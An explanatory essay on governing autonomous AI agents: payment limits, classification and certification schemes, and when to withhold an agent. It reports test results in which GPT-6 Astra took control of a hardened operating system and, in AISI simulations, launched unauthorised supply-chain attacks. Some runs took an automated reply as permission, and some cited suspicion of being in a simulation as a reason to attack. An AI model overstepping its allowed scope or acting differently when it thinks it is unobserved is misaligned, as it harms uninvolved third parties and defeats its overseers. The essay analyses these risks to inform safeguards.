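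A bank that lets an AI agent make payments needs technical limits before any failure. A Mondaq article sorts agents by complexity (roughly, whether a person can understand what they are doing in time) and by consequence, and puts payments at the top of the consequence scale. If an agent makes 20,000 payments a day and staff approve only the largest 100, a fault could send £400 to the wrong account 2,000 times in an hour. Staff would see none of these payments because each is too small to need approval, and the bank would lose £800,000. A cap on the hourly total paid to any one account would prevent most of that loss.

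The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires European banks to restrict access to their systems whether or not an agent has failed. A failure provides evidence about which limit was too loose. The bank also has to decide what the agent may do during the investigation, and it could reasonably stop all payments to new recipients until it knows the cause.

Neither supervision nor a single barrier is enough for the model under test, even at the start. The developer has switched off the filters, nobody is there to answer the agent's questions, and the agent is good at the kind of attack that could get it out of the sandbox. If it escapes, the harm falls on people who had no say in the test. After an escape, the developer should assume that the sandbox has further flaws and stop such tests until it has evidence that a new sandbox can contain the agent.

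One of OpenAI's policies ties safeguards to a model's capability, so they can apply before any failure has been documented. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level after the model combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI says this level calls for safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development as well as before deployment.

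### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether more capable models misbehave more. In July, agents in its tests attacked real targets, and the institute then studied the same behaviour in a simulation.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult cyber security exercise in which other AI models simulated every computer, website and person. In the exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. The researchers counted how often a model tried to plant harmful code in outside software that it had no permission to attack. They ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with the developers' filters switched off.

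GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

These figures measure what the models did, which depends on inclination as well as capability. Models sometimes got stuck at an early step, such as creating a false identity, and ran out of time. A more skilled model with the same inclination would have got further. Astra also remarked more often that its surroundings looked simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Its reasoning was sometimes wrong, as when it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers can't say how much of the increase is explained by Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation. The figures also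 don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke attacks.

The study also shows why autonomy matters. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it asked permission for a particular action in 82 per cent of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. A human supervisor could have refused, and would have had more opportunities to stop Astra than the two older, less capable models, which never asked. However, Astra also often attacked without asking.

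In the same ten scenarios, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a large improvement for one sentence, but 8 per cent is still far too high for a model with access to real systems.

In a later, more direct test of capability, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and asked models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

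Supervisors therefore have less time when an agent is more capable. A good security team would still be able to notice something within fifteen hours, but the simulated company had no such team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove a model could evade one.

OpenAI reports the opposite result from its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because ordinary coding jobs can usually be finished honestly, whereas AISI's scenarios began after every honest attempt had failed. If which model behaves better depends on the task, a deployer cannot rely on a single safety grade for a model and has to ask how it behaves in the setting where it will work.

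### Whether anyone can classify agents reliably

Classification depends on measurements that can be badly wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A mistake in the network's set-up made the start easier than AISI intended, so the test may have overstated the model's ability. Tests commonly understate ability too. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power, so a finding that an agent "cannot" do something may only mean that the tester allowed too little.

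Defenders of classification can reply that uncertainty is a reason to start an agent in a stricter class, which the deployer can relax later. Deployers can also use failures to correct mistakes in classification. If the web designer's coding assistant reaches the live database, he has learned that he misjudged its setting, and he should apply the safeguards for a live database even if the agent did no damage.

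A classification can also go out of date. The manager may assess the e-mail agent in January, connect it to a courier's website in March and forget to reassess it. The developer may replace the model in April without the manager noticing. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A new tool would require a renewal, which could be quick if the change was minor. The scheme works only if someone reports the change or the system blocks any tool that the certificate doesn't cover.

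*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its permissions. At level A2, a person or an equivalent outside check must confirm consequential actions before the agent takes them. At A3, the agent may act alone within set bounds. The shop could move its agent from A3 to A2 on the day the courier's website goes live, then back to A3 after testing. The agent would keep its tools, but the clerk would have more actions to approve while it was at A2.

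The most serious objection is that firms classify their own agents. In ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, the user chooses the agent's autonomy level, and the agent is scored from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to systems and how widely harm could spread. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation.

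This prevents a firm from hiding one severe risk among eleven mild ones, but it makes the top tier very broad. The furniture shop's e-mail agent belongs there, alongside the bank's payment agent, because nobody can undo a leak. A manager who doesn't want to pay an outside validator has a reason to score reversibility as 2. None of the twelve dimensions measures the skill of the underlying model, so replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra could leave every score the same. Liu and colleagues, however, advise users to reassess an agent when its capabilities change.

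Outside assessment would reduce the temptation, because an outsider is less likely than the shop's manager to choose the answer that saves the shop money. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a developer would submit its agent to a government agency, nonprofit or company, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The assessor would run its own tests, starting with no human help and adding more until the agent succeeded. These tests partly measure capability, since a better model needs less help. A company paid by developers might also be reluctant to fail them.

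### When to withhold an agent

For some agents, no available safeguard may be good enough. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. It says developers should avoid systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and it favors semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. The argument is based on a review of agent products and research that weighs benefits against risks, not on an experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

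Similar demands multiplied in 2026, including from state attorneys general and the four nonprofits that sued five AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that by August, test results were forcing the laboratories themselves to rethink some safety assumptions. A business adviser writing on Mondaq recommends that companies begin with simple personal assistants and move on to internal office work, then perhaps to narrowly defined customer service. The adviser says they should attempt complex, high-consequence work only with a compelling reason and a very experienced team, and be ready to pause until the tools for controlling agents catch up.

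These demands place the burden of proof on whoever puts an agent to work, because that person is taking a risk with other people's money, records or computers. If they cannot show that supervision will catch a harmful action or that a limit will block it, the people at risk can rely only on the agent's good behaviour, which isn't reasonable after a documented failure.

Opponents reply that nobody can show a safeguard works without running the agent. A developer that stopped all testing would never learn whether its sandbox holds or what its model can do. Simulations such as AISI's reduce the risk of testing because the agent cannot reach anyone real, but a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. The need for tests therefore justifies running a dangerous agent in isolation, but not connecting it to a network that might lead to the internet.

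Withholding an agent can also harm people, if it would have caught fraud or found a security flaw before criminals did. Other developers may release something similar anyway. AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a model may therefore delay the spread of similar capabilities by only a few months, though that could be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws the model has found.

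Deciding how much proof to require is harder. A practical standard would require evidence about the particular agent in the setting where it will be used, such as the results of repeated attempts to make it break the rule, with an acceptable failure rate agreed beforehand. Requiring certainty would keep every agent out of use, just as no bank can prove that its staff will never steal. The furniture shop could meet the practical standard in an afternoon by using invented customers, but OpenAI could not have met it when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

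The argument is therefore stronger against particular uses of agents than against developing them at all. If a bank cannot show that its agent recognises fraudulent new recipients, it can still let the agent pay the electricity company, whose account details staff have already checked, and set the payment system to block payments to anyone else.
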